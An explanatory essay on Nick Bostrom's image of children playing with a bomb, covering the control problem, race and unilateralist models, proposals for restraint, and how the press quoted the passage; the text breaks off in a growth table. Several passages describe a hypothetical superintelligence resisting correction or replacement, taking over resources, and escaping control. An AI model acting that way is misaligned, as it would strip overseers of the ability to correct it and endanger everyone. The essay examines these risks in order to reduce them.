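# Nick Bostrom's image of children playing with a bomb

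## What the passage says and what work it calls for

On the last two pages of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compares humanity to small children playing with a bomb. The book is about machines that might surpass human intelligence, how fast that could happen, and what people could do to survive it. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, wrote it while directing the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre he had founded at the University of Oxford.

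The comparison relies on four terms. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest (p. 22). An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs as an early machine designs a somewhat better one, which is then better at designing the next (p. 29). The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend (pp. 127–128). An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential (p. 115).

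The explosion metaphor comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. As Bostrom recounts in his first chapter, Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Bostrom takes the word literally from early on. He hopes in the same chapter that people will learn to make "the detonation survivable", and he opens his chapter on the control problem by asking whether a "controlled detonation" is possible (p. 127). A controlled detonation is one that somebody wants, and that sense is missing from the closing passage, at least at first.

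### The closing passage

In the sentence after the image, Bostrom justifies it by pointing to a mismatch between "the power of our plaything and the immaturity of our conduct" (p. 259). His complaint is about how people behave, though the children could easily be taken to represent ignorance, since small children do not know what a bomb is. Readers who met the image in *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile, had little chance of noticing this, because the profile leaves out the sentence about conduct and goes straight from the bomb to a later sentence about ticking.

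An earlier scenario in the book shows what immature conduct might look like among adults (pp. 117–118). Driverless trucks and military drones have accidents, but each smarter generation of software has fewer, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. Anyone who warns that this trend could reverse at some higher level of intelligence faces a record of failed alarms, large industries with money at stake, scientists with careers at stake, and safety rituals that slow nothing down. People carry on partly out of honest error, since the evidence up to that point does favour the optimists, and partly because they have reasons to continue despite having heard the warning.

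Bostrom continues that humanity is not ready for superintelligence and will not be for a long time. Being unprepared would matter less with most technologies, because people learn from accidents. He thinks superintelligence allows no second attempt, because one with the wrong goals would prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals (p. vii). The number of failures of the worst kind is therefore "either zero or one" (p. 120).

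Nobody knows when the bomb will go off, but a child who holds it to an ear can hear a faint ticking. Bostrom does not claim that time is short, although the ticking seems to imply it. He writes in the preface that no part of his argument depends on a breakthrough being near (p. vii). In the expert surveys he reports, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075 (p. 19), and he thought the experts had put too little weight on late dates (p. 20). The ticking also fits poorly with the next paragraph, where the bomb goes off when a child presses a button. A ticking bomb has a timer and will go off by itself. An intelligence explosion is more like the bomb with the button, since somebody has to build the machine.

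For a single child, the sensible course would be to put the bomb down gently, back out of the room and find an adult. Bostrom then rules out each of these options. Putting the bomb down fails because there are many children, each with a separate trigger. He calls the chance that all of them will show sense "almost negligible", and expects "some little idiot" to press the button out of curiosity. He and two colleagues had analysed this situation in a 2013 working paper.

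Backing out of the room fails because the blast would "bring down the entire firmament". This phrase relies on an argument from chapters 7 and 8. The first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could oppose it. High intelligence does not bring good values with it, so the system might want only to calculate the digits of pi. Yet almost any goal, even that one, is easier to reach with more matter and energy and with nobody able to interfere (pp. 115–116). Such a system would have reason to take over the Earth and then spread outwards at some fraction of the speed of light (p. 114), leaving people nowhere to escape to. Bostrom admits that this reasoning has loose ends (p. 116) and concludes only that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome. He omits that qualification from the bomb passage, a hundred and forty pages later.

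Bostrom gives the adult one short sentence, saying that there is no grown-up in sight. He does not say who the adult would have been. An authority able to take the bomb from all the children at once would fit the role.

Bostrom considers fear more fitting than exhilaration, but he recommends "a bitter determination to be as competent as we can", the mood of someone preparing for an exam that will either realise their dreams or destroy them. Unlike the bomb, the exam can end well, usually because the student worked beforehand. This is nearer to what Bostrom believed. He thought extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were both somewhat likelier than a middling one (p. 20). In The Register's *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising* (2015), he described his view as balanced and saw a good chance of "a really utopian future" if people got their act together.

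On the last page, Bostrom tells readers who might take all this too hard that he is not prescribing fanaticism. The explosion may be many decades off, he writes, and part of the challenge is to keep one's common sense and "good-humored decency" while working on it (p. 260). He then calls reducing existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". Taking the impersonal perspective means judging a policy by everyone's interests, including those of people who will exist only if that policy is adopted. In the previous chapter, he noted that people who take a person-affecting perspective, which counts only those who exist now or will exist in any case, have more reason to hurry, because without radical new technology almost everyone now alive will be dead within a century (p. 245). He returned to that consideration in 2026 with the image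 of risky surgery.

### How to choose a problem

In the pages just before the image (pp. 255–259), Bostrom describes what this bitter determination should be applied to. He begins with a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of doing something important and didn't. The idea behind the joke is that a discovery makes knowledge available earlier than it otherwise would have been. If others would have proved the theorem ten years later, the discovery is worth whatever it is worth to have the theorem for those ten years, however deep it is. That may be a lot if people use the result at once or if it is a step towards something urgent, but it is often little.

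Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, or even a moderately enhanced human, would be better at the eternal questions than anyone now living. He concludes, uncomfortably for a philosopher, that it makes sense to leave some of those questions for later and work on improving the chance that humanity will have competent successors at all (p. 256). In an endnote, he limits this to some of the best minds, at the margin, and says he would not have everybody abandon pure mathematics or philosophy (p. 304).

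Bostrom's tests for choosing a problem follow from this (pp. 256–257). The problem should be urgent, meaning that people need the solution before the intelligence explosion. Work on it should be robustly positive in value, doing good across a wide range of scenarios by means that are acceptable on a wide range of moral views. The problem should also be elastic, so that one more unit of effort brings the solution noticeably closer. Bostrom thinks encouraging kindness is urgent and quite robustly good, but probably not very elastic, since nobody has a breakthrough idea for how to do it.

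An example with invented numbers shows how the tests work together. A gifted mathematician can spend her career on a famous conjecture, which she would settle ten years before anyone else, or on a method for controlling advanced AI, which she would find only three years before anyone else. If only the number of years mattered, she should choose the conjecture. But suppose that nobody has any use for the conjecture in those ten years, while the control method is worth a great deal if it exists before the intelligence explosion and nothing afterwards. If the explosion has a 3% chance of happening in any given year of the period, having the method three years sooner adds nine percentage points to the chance of having it in time. She can work this out from a rough probability, without knowing when the explosion will happen. The control problem is also elastic, because one career brings the solution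 forward by years.

Whether her work is robustly positive depends on what else it does. Suppose the same mathematics also helps other people build more capable machines. The method still arrives three years earlier, but the explosion now comes four years earlier, so she loses three points instead of gaining nine. Bostrom warns of this kind of case when he says that work that "burns down the AI fuse" could easily do more harm than good (p. 259).

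A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 29* (2015), the last post of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, objected to the preference for robust projects. A safe project might do 10 units of good whatever happens, while a bold one has even chances of doing 100 units of good or 60 of harm. The bold one is worth 20 on average, so anyone who maximises expected value will choose it. Preferring the safe one merely because the odds are unclear is ambiguity aversion, which the commenter considered usually undesirable. Another participant found the advice hard to reconcile with ordinary consequentialism, unless Bostrom meant it as a rule of thumb for maximising value.

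The first commenter also supplied a defence. If people tend to overestimate the good their projects will do and underestimate the harm, they will overrate the bold ones. If the true harm in the example is 90 rather than 60, the bold project is worth 5, and the safe one is better. The commenter found this plausible but noted, fairly, that Bostrom had not argued it. The reason Bostrom gives on page 256 is that well-meant efforts may backfire and that one should limit the risk of active harm. The defence is still a good one, because people who pick the best-looking of many uncertain projects will tend to pick one they have overestimated, even if nobody is vain or careless. Robustness then corrects the estimates, and expected value remains the goal.

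Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, disagreed with Bostrom about elasticity. *Superintelligence 29* reprints an interview in which Ng compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. He said the trouble might come in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to do anything productive about it now. A participant in the group thought this partly reasonable for technical work but saw a flaw in the comparison. Overpopulation on Mars would give clear signs of its approach, while the moment when technical safety research becomes possible might give none and might come too late.

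### What Bostrom would have people do

Bostrom thinks the aims that best meet the tests are strategic analysis and capacity-building. Strategic analysis is his term for the search for crucial considerations, ideas that could change people's minds about which way to push and not just how (p. 257). His discussion of whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, is an example (pp. 242–245). Emulation looks safer than artificial intelligence because a copied person would probably have human motives. But research towards it could instead let engineers build brain-like AI without those motives, which may be especially unsafe. Even if emulation came first, artificial intelligence would still follow, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. A donor who funded emulation research after considering only its apparent safety might therefore have done harm. On the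 other hand, emulations running 100,000 times faster than a brain could put fifty thousand years of thought into the control problem during a six-month lead. Bostrom ends up unsure, and finds the emulation-first route attractive only for someone quite pessimistic about people managing the arrival of AI themselves.

Bostrom concedes in an endnote that more insight is not always better, because strategic information can be harmful, for instance among competitors in a race (p. 304).

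Capacity means having people and money ready to move once someone knows where they should go (p. 258). Bostrom wants donors who understand existential risk to get involved early, while they can still shape the culture of the field. He would even give up some short-term technical progress to recruit people who care about safety. He imagines a team that has spent years and millions of dollars on a prototype AI, which is beginning to work when someone finds that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He hopes the team would scrap the prototype, but fears it would find reasons to doubt the finding. He grants that it is hard to build an institution that will destroy its own work on speculative grounds. The example is probably the chapter's clearest account of what mature conduct would require.

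Bostrom comes to technical safety work only after this, though a reader of the previous six chapters might have expected it first. He lists this work, including research on the control problem, among some "particular measures", and attaches the warning about the fuse. Another measure is promoting best practices among AI researchers (p. 259). He says researchers should spread whatever progress they have made on control, and limit what a system can do during experiments with strong self-improvement. They should also declare a commitment to safety and promise to do more as superintelligence comes closer. Bostrom knows that pious words don't make anything safe, but he thinks that people who say them may gradually come to mean them.

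In May 2015 Bostrom gave The Register a ranking that is missing from the book. He said more research on the control problem looked like the thing that could help most. More peace and harmony would be great, but he found it hard to see what three extra people or an extra million dollars would do for them. This is the elasticity test applied to money. In the same interview he likened humanity to "an infant or a teenager" with increasingly powerful instruments in its hands, and he proposed speeding up the growth of wisdom and of the ability to solve global coordination problems. That cure for immaturity differs from his best use of the next million dollars, but the two need not be inconsistent, since wisdom can matter more and still be harder to increase with money.

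In the passage, a sensible child would put the bomb down, and Bostrom gives up on this only because the other children will not follow. His interview with The Register differs on this point, because there he presented his message as quite different from a call to stop. He spoke of his fascination with what technology can do and of problems with AI that almost everyone had ignored until recently.

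Bostrom thought that neglect had ended by the time of *Letter from Utopia*, a later interview with Andy Fitch. He said the book had achieved its aim of drawing attention to the risk, and the task now was to steer the concern in a constructive direction and recruit very bright researchers. He also worried that AI developers might feel cast as villains, close ranks and deny that there was any risk. His image of a "little idiot" with a finger on the button probably made that reaction more likely.

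### The sparrows and the owl

The book opens with another image, a fable placed before the preface. A flock of sparrows, tired from building nests, imagines how easy life would be with an owl to help, and sets off to find an egg or an abandoned owlet. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should first learn to tame owls. The elder of the flock replies that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait.

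The sparrows in the fable reasonably hope that an owl could build nests, mind the young and watch for the cat, while the children have nothing to gain from the bomb except play. An owl also grows up and acts for itself, which makes it closer to the control problem than a bomb is. Bostrom drew much the same distinction when he talked to Fitch. He said that nuclear technology is relatively simple to control and the main danger is that somebody will use it on purpose, whereas superintelligence might be very hard to direct. But the bomb image makes it vivid that one careless child could set it off and that the others could not get away.

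The fable also represents people who want to help. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work out how to tame owls, and soon find it very difficult, especially with no owl to practise on. They keep at it, afraid that the flock will come back with an owl egg before they have finished. Bostrom does not say how the story ends, but he dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

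## Why the children do not simply put the bomb down

Bostrom calls the chance that all the children will put the bomb down "almost negligible" but gives no figure. He could be right even if the children are fairly sensible. Suppose that n actors can each start an intelligence explosion, and that each does so in a given year with probability p, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten actors at 5% each, this is about 40%. The chance that all ten hold back for ten years is about 0.6%.

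The risk depends heavily on p, each actor's yearly chance of pressing. If p is 0.1% instead of 5%, the risk over ten years is only about 10%. The risk also depends on each actor deciding independently, "whatever the others do". If all ten made a single joint decision each year, with a 5% chance of going ahead, the ten-year risk would be 40% instead of 99%. That is much lower but still not safe, because a 5% yearly risk accumulates. Bostrom's pessimism therefore depends on there being many actors who decide separately, each with an appreciable chance of pressing.

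### Pressing the button with good intentions

Bostrom's "little idiot" presses the button out of curiosity, but well-meaning and careful people can produce the same result, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of many actors can take a step alone. The most optimistic of them then decides, so harmful steps happen too often.

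"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a model in which any one of several actors can take a step alone, and each wants to take it only if it would do good overall. Nobody knows the step's true value, so each actor relies on an estimate that contains a random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lone actor wrongly goes ahead when the error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. If five actors make independent estimates, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.84^5, or about 42%, so at least one goes ahead about 58% of the time. With ten actors, this rises to 82%. This happens even though none of the actors is biased and their average estimate would probably have given the right answer.

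The curse is weaker when the harm is large compared with the errors. If the true value were −3, a group of five actors would go wrong less than 1% of the time. The curse can still apply to human extinction, even though nearly everyone recognises extinction as bad, because the actors are estimating the value of building a particular machine. That machine might cure most diseases or kill everyone, and informed people disagree enormously about which is more likely, so the errors can be as large as the stakes.

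The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced such a choice in 1939, when he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he first resolved to keep quiet, and other physicists may well have done the same. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat.

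People can avoid the curse if they stop acting on their own first estimates. One way is for each person to require a higher estimate of an action's value when more people could take it. On the paper's assumptions about how valuable such actions usually are, four actors should each require an estimate above 1, which in its example cuts the chance of a mistake from about 50% to 9%. A majority vote also works, cutting the chance among five actors from 58% to about 3%. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and the moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975. The case is encouraging, though the pause lasted less than a year and involved only one profession.

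*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not afflict all agents, because people who know they are fallible will act cautiously. That is true of those people, but nearly everyone would have to be this cautious to keep the bomb from going off, and the person most likely to set it off is one who has not considered that they might be wrong.

Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a push towards independence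 did them good. Another reason to distrust the record is that it cannot include a mistake that left nobody alive to record it. Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 is on record because Australians survived it, though the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

### How a race makes careful teams careless

The unilateralist's curse assumes that everybody wants the common good. Rivalry makes things worse. Bostrom summarises a model of it in Box 13 of the book (pp. 247–248), and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the full version.

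Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose safety 0.7, its AI works as intended with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

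Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth the safety level s times the enmity e. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. A team stops cutting when the gain and loss balance, at s = µ/(en), or keeps full safety if that number exceeds 1. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the risk of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these risks to zero and 60%.

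Information raises the risk above this level. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader who can see a rival close behind cannot afford much caution. The formulas give these risks when enmity is full and µ = 2, so that differences in capability can matter up to twice as much as safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
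| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Box 13 simplifies two of the results. Bostrom writes that more competitors mean more risk in every scenario, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With µ = 5 and enmity at one half, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five, because only weak teams gamble in this case and a weak team seldom wins against four others. Public information can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little, though complete ignorance is always safest.

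The model explains recklessness better than it explains why anyone enters the race, because every team in it has already decided to build. It also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting a known disadvantage in the race, which nobody can do while the control problem remains unsolved. In reality, a team may race alone if it wrongly believes that a rival is close. Bostrom observes that the Allies would probably have developed the atomic bomb more slowly if they had not wrongly believed that Germany was close (p. 246). In an endnote, he relays a report that cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, expected their government not to restrain AI research even in the face of catastrophe, for fear of rival powers (p. 302).

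### Whether people could hold back

Bostrom thinks restraint can be useful. Scientists often object to funding cuts by saying that somebody else will do the work anyway, but they rarely use the same argument against an increase. He imagines one of them reporting that a device will soon destroy the world and adding, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" (p. 229). Even if every possible technology arrives eventually, he argues, it matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He can believe this and still be pessimistic about the children, because a delay can be valuable even if it is temporary.

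Bostrom also describes a population that would put the bomb down every year (pp. 301–302). Unlike the children, these people share a single button and vote on whether to press it. Most people have much less than a 1% chance of dying in the next year. If waiting another year made the explosion a percentage point safer, most of them would vote to wait, and next year's voters would do the same. The explosion might then never happen, even if everyone agreed that it should happen at some point. Bostrom doubts this would happen in practice, partly because of coordination failures.

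The number of buttons depends partly on cost. If a superintelligence needs a huge stock of specialised chips, only a few companies and states can build one, and they can watch each other. Their choices are then not independent, so the calculation with ten separate actors gives too high a figure.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people worried about extinction had dismissed restraint too quickly. Societies already hold back valuable technologies, and her examples include human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also argued that coordination doesn't always need a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because it doesn't appeal to them, and a machine that would probably kill its makers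 ought to be similarly unattractive once they understand it.

Grace also questions whether AI development is an arms race at all. In her simplest game, a player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so both build. In a second game, any building destroys everyone, so neither player should build. In a third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everyone, in which case each player loses ten units. If the other player holds back, a player loses one unit on average by building and nothing by holding back. If the other player builds, a player loses six on average by building and ten by holding back. Each player should therefore do what the other does, and two players who trust each other can both hold back.

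With these payoffs, building alone becomes attractive once the chance of doom drops below 45%. That is a serious difficulty for Grace, because she reports that the median machine learning researcher put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. She stresses that the payoffs are invented, and if extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8%, in the middle of the researchers' range. But the players may disagree about the chance of doom, and the one with the lowest estimate has the strongest reason to build. This is the unilateralist's curse again, and it is probably the best reply to Grace. It does not refute her case for trying, since spreading good information would also bring the estimates closer together.

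Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, went much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling for a worldwide ban. Their online supplement *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations. Governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in facilities open to international inspectors. In another supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that no state would cheat if its leaders understood what they were building, because the race is "a race to suicide". As a last resort, they would accept military force against a state that pressed ahead.

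The ban's proponents concede that a leader who saw a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might go ahead. The ban therefore depends on governments sharing the proponents' near-certainty of disaster. Critics say that each state would be tempted to defect even from a moratorium that left all of them better off. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a country stopping alone would give China a huge lead. The institute noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. In the paper's own model, a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest, though the paper finds limited room for one at present.

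Enforcement is also difficult because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Estimates in *The Closing Window* (2026) range from 3 to 60 times less each year. Sixteen H100 chips at full rated speed would need about two years for a training run at the draft treaty's limit. After two years of threefold improvements, the same chips could get the same result in under three months. If progress continued until one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, controls on computing would probably fail altogether. The draft treaty lets its agency lower the limits and restrict research, but inspectors would then have to police ideas as well as chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a similar agreement, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,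 but they admit that the political will does not yet exist.

### The missing adult

A body able to enforce such a ban would be close to the grown-up whom Bostrom could not see. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he examined what such a grown-up would need to do. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been useful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His hypothesis is that continued development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless people leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and some people are willing to cause great destruction.

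Bostrom considers two general remedies. Much stronger preventive policing could stop a lone child from setting off the bomb, and stronger global governance could stop states from racing each other. At its most extreme, the policing would require everyone to wear a device with cameras and microphones. Bostrom acknowledges that an authority with these powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove.

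*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticises Bostrom's argument. In a discussion of the essay, one participant says that mass surveillance is worthwhile only if governments use it to stop the disaster and do no greater harm afterwards, and considers neither likely under any familiar form of government. Better vaccines or protective equipment might deal with a deadly pathogen instead. Another participant complains that the essay treats Bostrom as an advocate of measures he only analyses. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to the measures. Technical defences are less promising against superintelligence, if Bostrom is right that the first superintelligence could overpower everybody else.

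Ben Goertzel, a general-purpose AI researcher, made a related criticism in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (2015). He read Bostrom as favouring heavy regulation, perhaps with advanced AI confined to a small set of government-approved researchers, and found this elitist. Bostrom's book gives some grounds for this reading, because he thinks an international project might have to isolate its scientists physically and let them communicate only through one vetted channel (p. 253). But he distinguishes the people who do the work from those who decide its aims, so all of humanity could sponsor a project that employed a single scientist. Even so, the sponsors would have to trust a handful of approved researchers, who could be as mistaken as anyone else and whose work few outsiders could check.

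For the time being, Bostrom recommended only modest steps. Developers should accept a norm that superintelligence is for the benefit of all humanity, and companies could promise to share any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year (p. 254). In the race model, such promises lower enmity because a team loses less when a rival wins, but they don't address the danger from a team that wrongly expects to win safely.

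### Triggers and restraint in 2026

Events in 2026 support both Bostrom's pessimism and the case against it. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. If a dangerous capability appears in a leading model, a great many people may have it a few months later, which leaves little time to agree on anything. But running a downloaded model is much easier than training a better one, so the figure does not show that thousands of people could start an intelligence explosion. It also does not show how fast the followers would advance if the leaders stopped.

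In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). This is evidence against the idea that competition always makes companies abandon caution, since OpenAI held back a finished product while its rivals were selling theirs. However, OpenAI had already built the model, and with a superintelligence, building it may be the dangerous step. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

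The United States government went further on June 12, when the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned nineteen days later, on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order of that month disclaims any licensing requirement. An authority can therefore make a leading company withdraw a powerful model, at least temporarily. But that authority answers to only one country, and it cannot recall a Chinese model that people elsewhere have already downloaded.

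## How the image was quoted, and whether there is a bomb

In the years after *Superintelligence* appeared, many AI researchers said there was no bomb, in which case it would not matter who holds the triggers. They were often responding to a shortened version of Bostrom's passage, because journalists who quoted the image kept the bomb and cut most of the rest.

### Which parts people quoted

Katja Grace stays close to the book in *Superintelligence 29*, her 2015 summary for the reading group. She describes humanity as "a large group of children holding triggers to a powerful bomb" and says the situation calls for people to be as competent as they can. Her readers had just finished the chapter, and she left out the ticking and the missing adult but kept the parts that bear on what they should do.

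One participant in the group discussed the children's immaturity, which hardly anyone else did. This commenter wrote that people needed a wider perspective more than safer weapons or cleverer inventors, and that they would be ready to build advanced AI once they stopped learning only from hindsight. That readiness would be hard to check, because a society that has gone a long time without a disaster may have been lucky rather than wise.

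*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), the New Yorker profile of Bostrom, reached a much larger audience that November. Khatchadourian ran the bomb and the ticking together, without the triggers or the call for competence beside them. He did write that humanity risked extinction if it managed the development of AI carelessly, so readers could gather that there was work to do, but not from the image.

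The profile mentions that Bostrom's institute had named a meeting room after Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who talked his captain out of a nuclear strike during the Cuban missile crisis. Arkhipov had to persuade only one man, whereas a sensible child in Bostrom's image would have to persuade all the others, because each child has a trigger. A reader who has seen only the bomb and the ticking cannot know that.

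In June 2016 the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, cut the image further when it headlined its interview with Bostrom "We're like children playing with a bomb". It also left out the words "before the prospect of an intelligence explosion", so someone who read only the headline could have thought that the bomb was the AI of 2016. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, quoted the same two sentences as the New Yorker, joined in the same way, and probably took them from the profile or from somebody who had copied it.

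Dario Amodei used a related image in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He heads Anthropic, a company that builds the AI he is worried about. He wrote that humanity was about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it was unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. Bostrom's passage included a similar complaint about conduct, which the press had cut. Amodei's image is more hopeful, since most adolescents grow up.

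### What the experts were asked

BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* gave the verdict "Not much" and cited a survey of when experts expect superintelligence. Such a survey looks like a good answer to Bostrom's image if a reader knows only about the bomb and the ticking sound. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, conducted the survey. He had already called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex".

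AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 the AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, sent an anonymous questionnaire to 193 of its fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Its one question quoted a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never.

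BioEdge reported that 92% of the experts considered superintelligence "beyond the foreseeable horizon". That figure combines the fellows who said never with those who said more than 25 years. But 60 of the 80 fellows who replied expected superintelligence to arrive at some point.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. Bostrom in effect held the same view, since he thought the expert forecasts in his own book were too early. Dafoe and Russell also objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had used a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers that did ask about danger. More than half of those who replied saw at least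 a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

Etzioni replied in November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that people should assess the risk with data, which his survey had supplied.

Dafoe and Russell had the stronger argument, because a distant date is no evidence that something is harmless. But 20 of the 80 fellows answered "never", and they were denying that there was a bomb. The survey on the other side has a weakness too, since researchers who know a lot about present systems may know little about the effects of a machine that nobody has built.

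Asking researchers what worries them most gives a different impression. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers said out-of-control AI worried them most, while 11% named malicious use. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about fraud this year.

### When to start work

Andrew Ng, who compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, thought it remote because he believed human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. As evidence, he pointed out in the interview reprinted in *Superintelligence 29* that English–Chinese translation systems had been trained on practically every text available in both languages, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people.

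The field did need new ideas, but one of the most important came two years later, in 2017, when researchers at Google published the transformer. They tested this network design mainly on translation, and the large language models that followed were built around it. Few people who read the paper that year could have recognised it as the moment to start worrying. This supports the reply a member of the reading group gave to Ng, that the time to begin might come without any clear sign.

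Dafoe and Russell gave an older example in MIT Technology Review. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's most eminent nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than a day later, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction. The example shows how little warning experts may be able to give, though a single mistake does not show that they usually underestimate progress.

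People can also defend early safety work without expecting AI to arrive soon. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that human-level machines would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but said that making them safe would take several decades of research and coordination. If the safety work takes 30 years and the machines are 40 years away, people who wait until the machines are ten years away will start 20 years too late. This argument fails if early work achieves nothing, as Ng believed, so the real disagreement is about whether anyone can make a machine safer before knowing how it will work.

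### What an explosion requires

Advanced AI could be dangerous without an explosion, but slower growth would give people more chances to notice mistakes and correct them. Bostrom describes the speed of growth with a simple formula:

dI/dt = O / R

The left-hand side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, increases. O is optimisation power, the effort put into improving the system. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's word for how hard it is to make the system more intelligent at a given point. At first people supply all the effort. Once the system can do useful research, O rises with I, because a more intelligent system is a better researcher.

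Suppose the system does all the work, so O = aI. If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (a/k)I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, so R = cI, then I cancels out and dI/dt = a/c. Intelligence grows by the same amount each year, because the system gets better at research exactly as fast as the research gets harder.

The table compares these cases with an intermediate one. Each system starts with an intelligence of 1 and improves at the same initial speed, chosen so that intelligence doubles every year if recalcitrance is constant.

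| Recalcitrance | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Constant | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1,024 |
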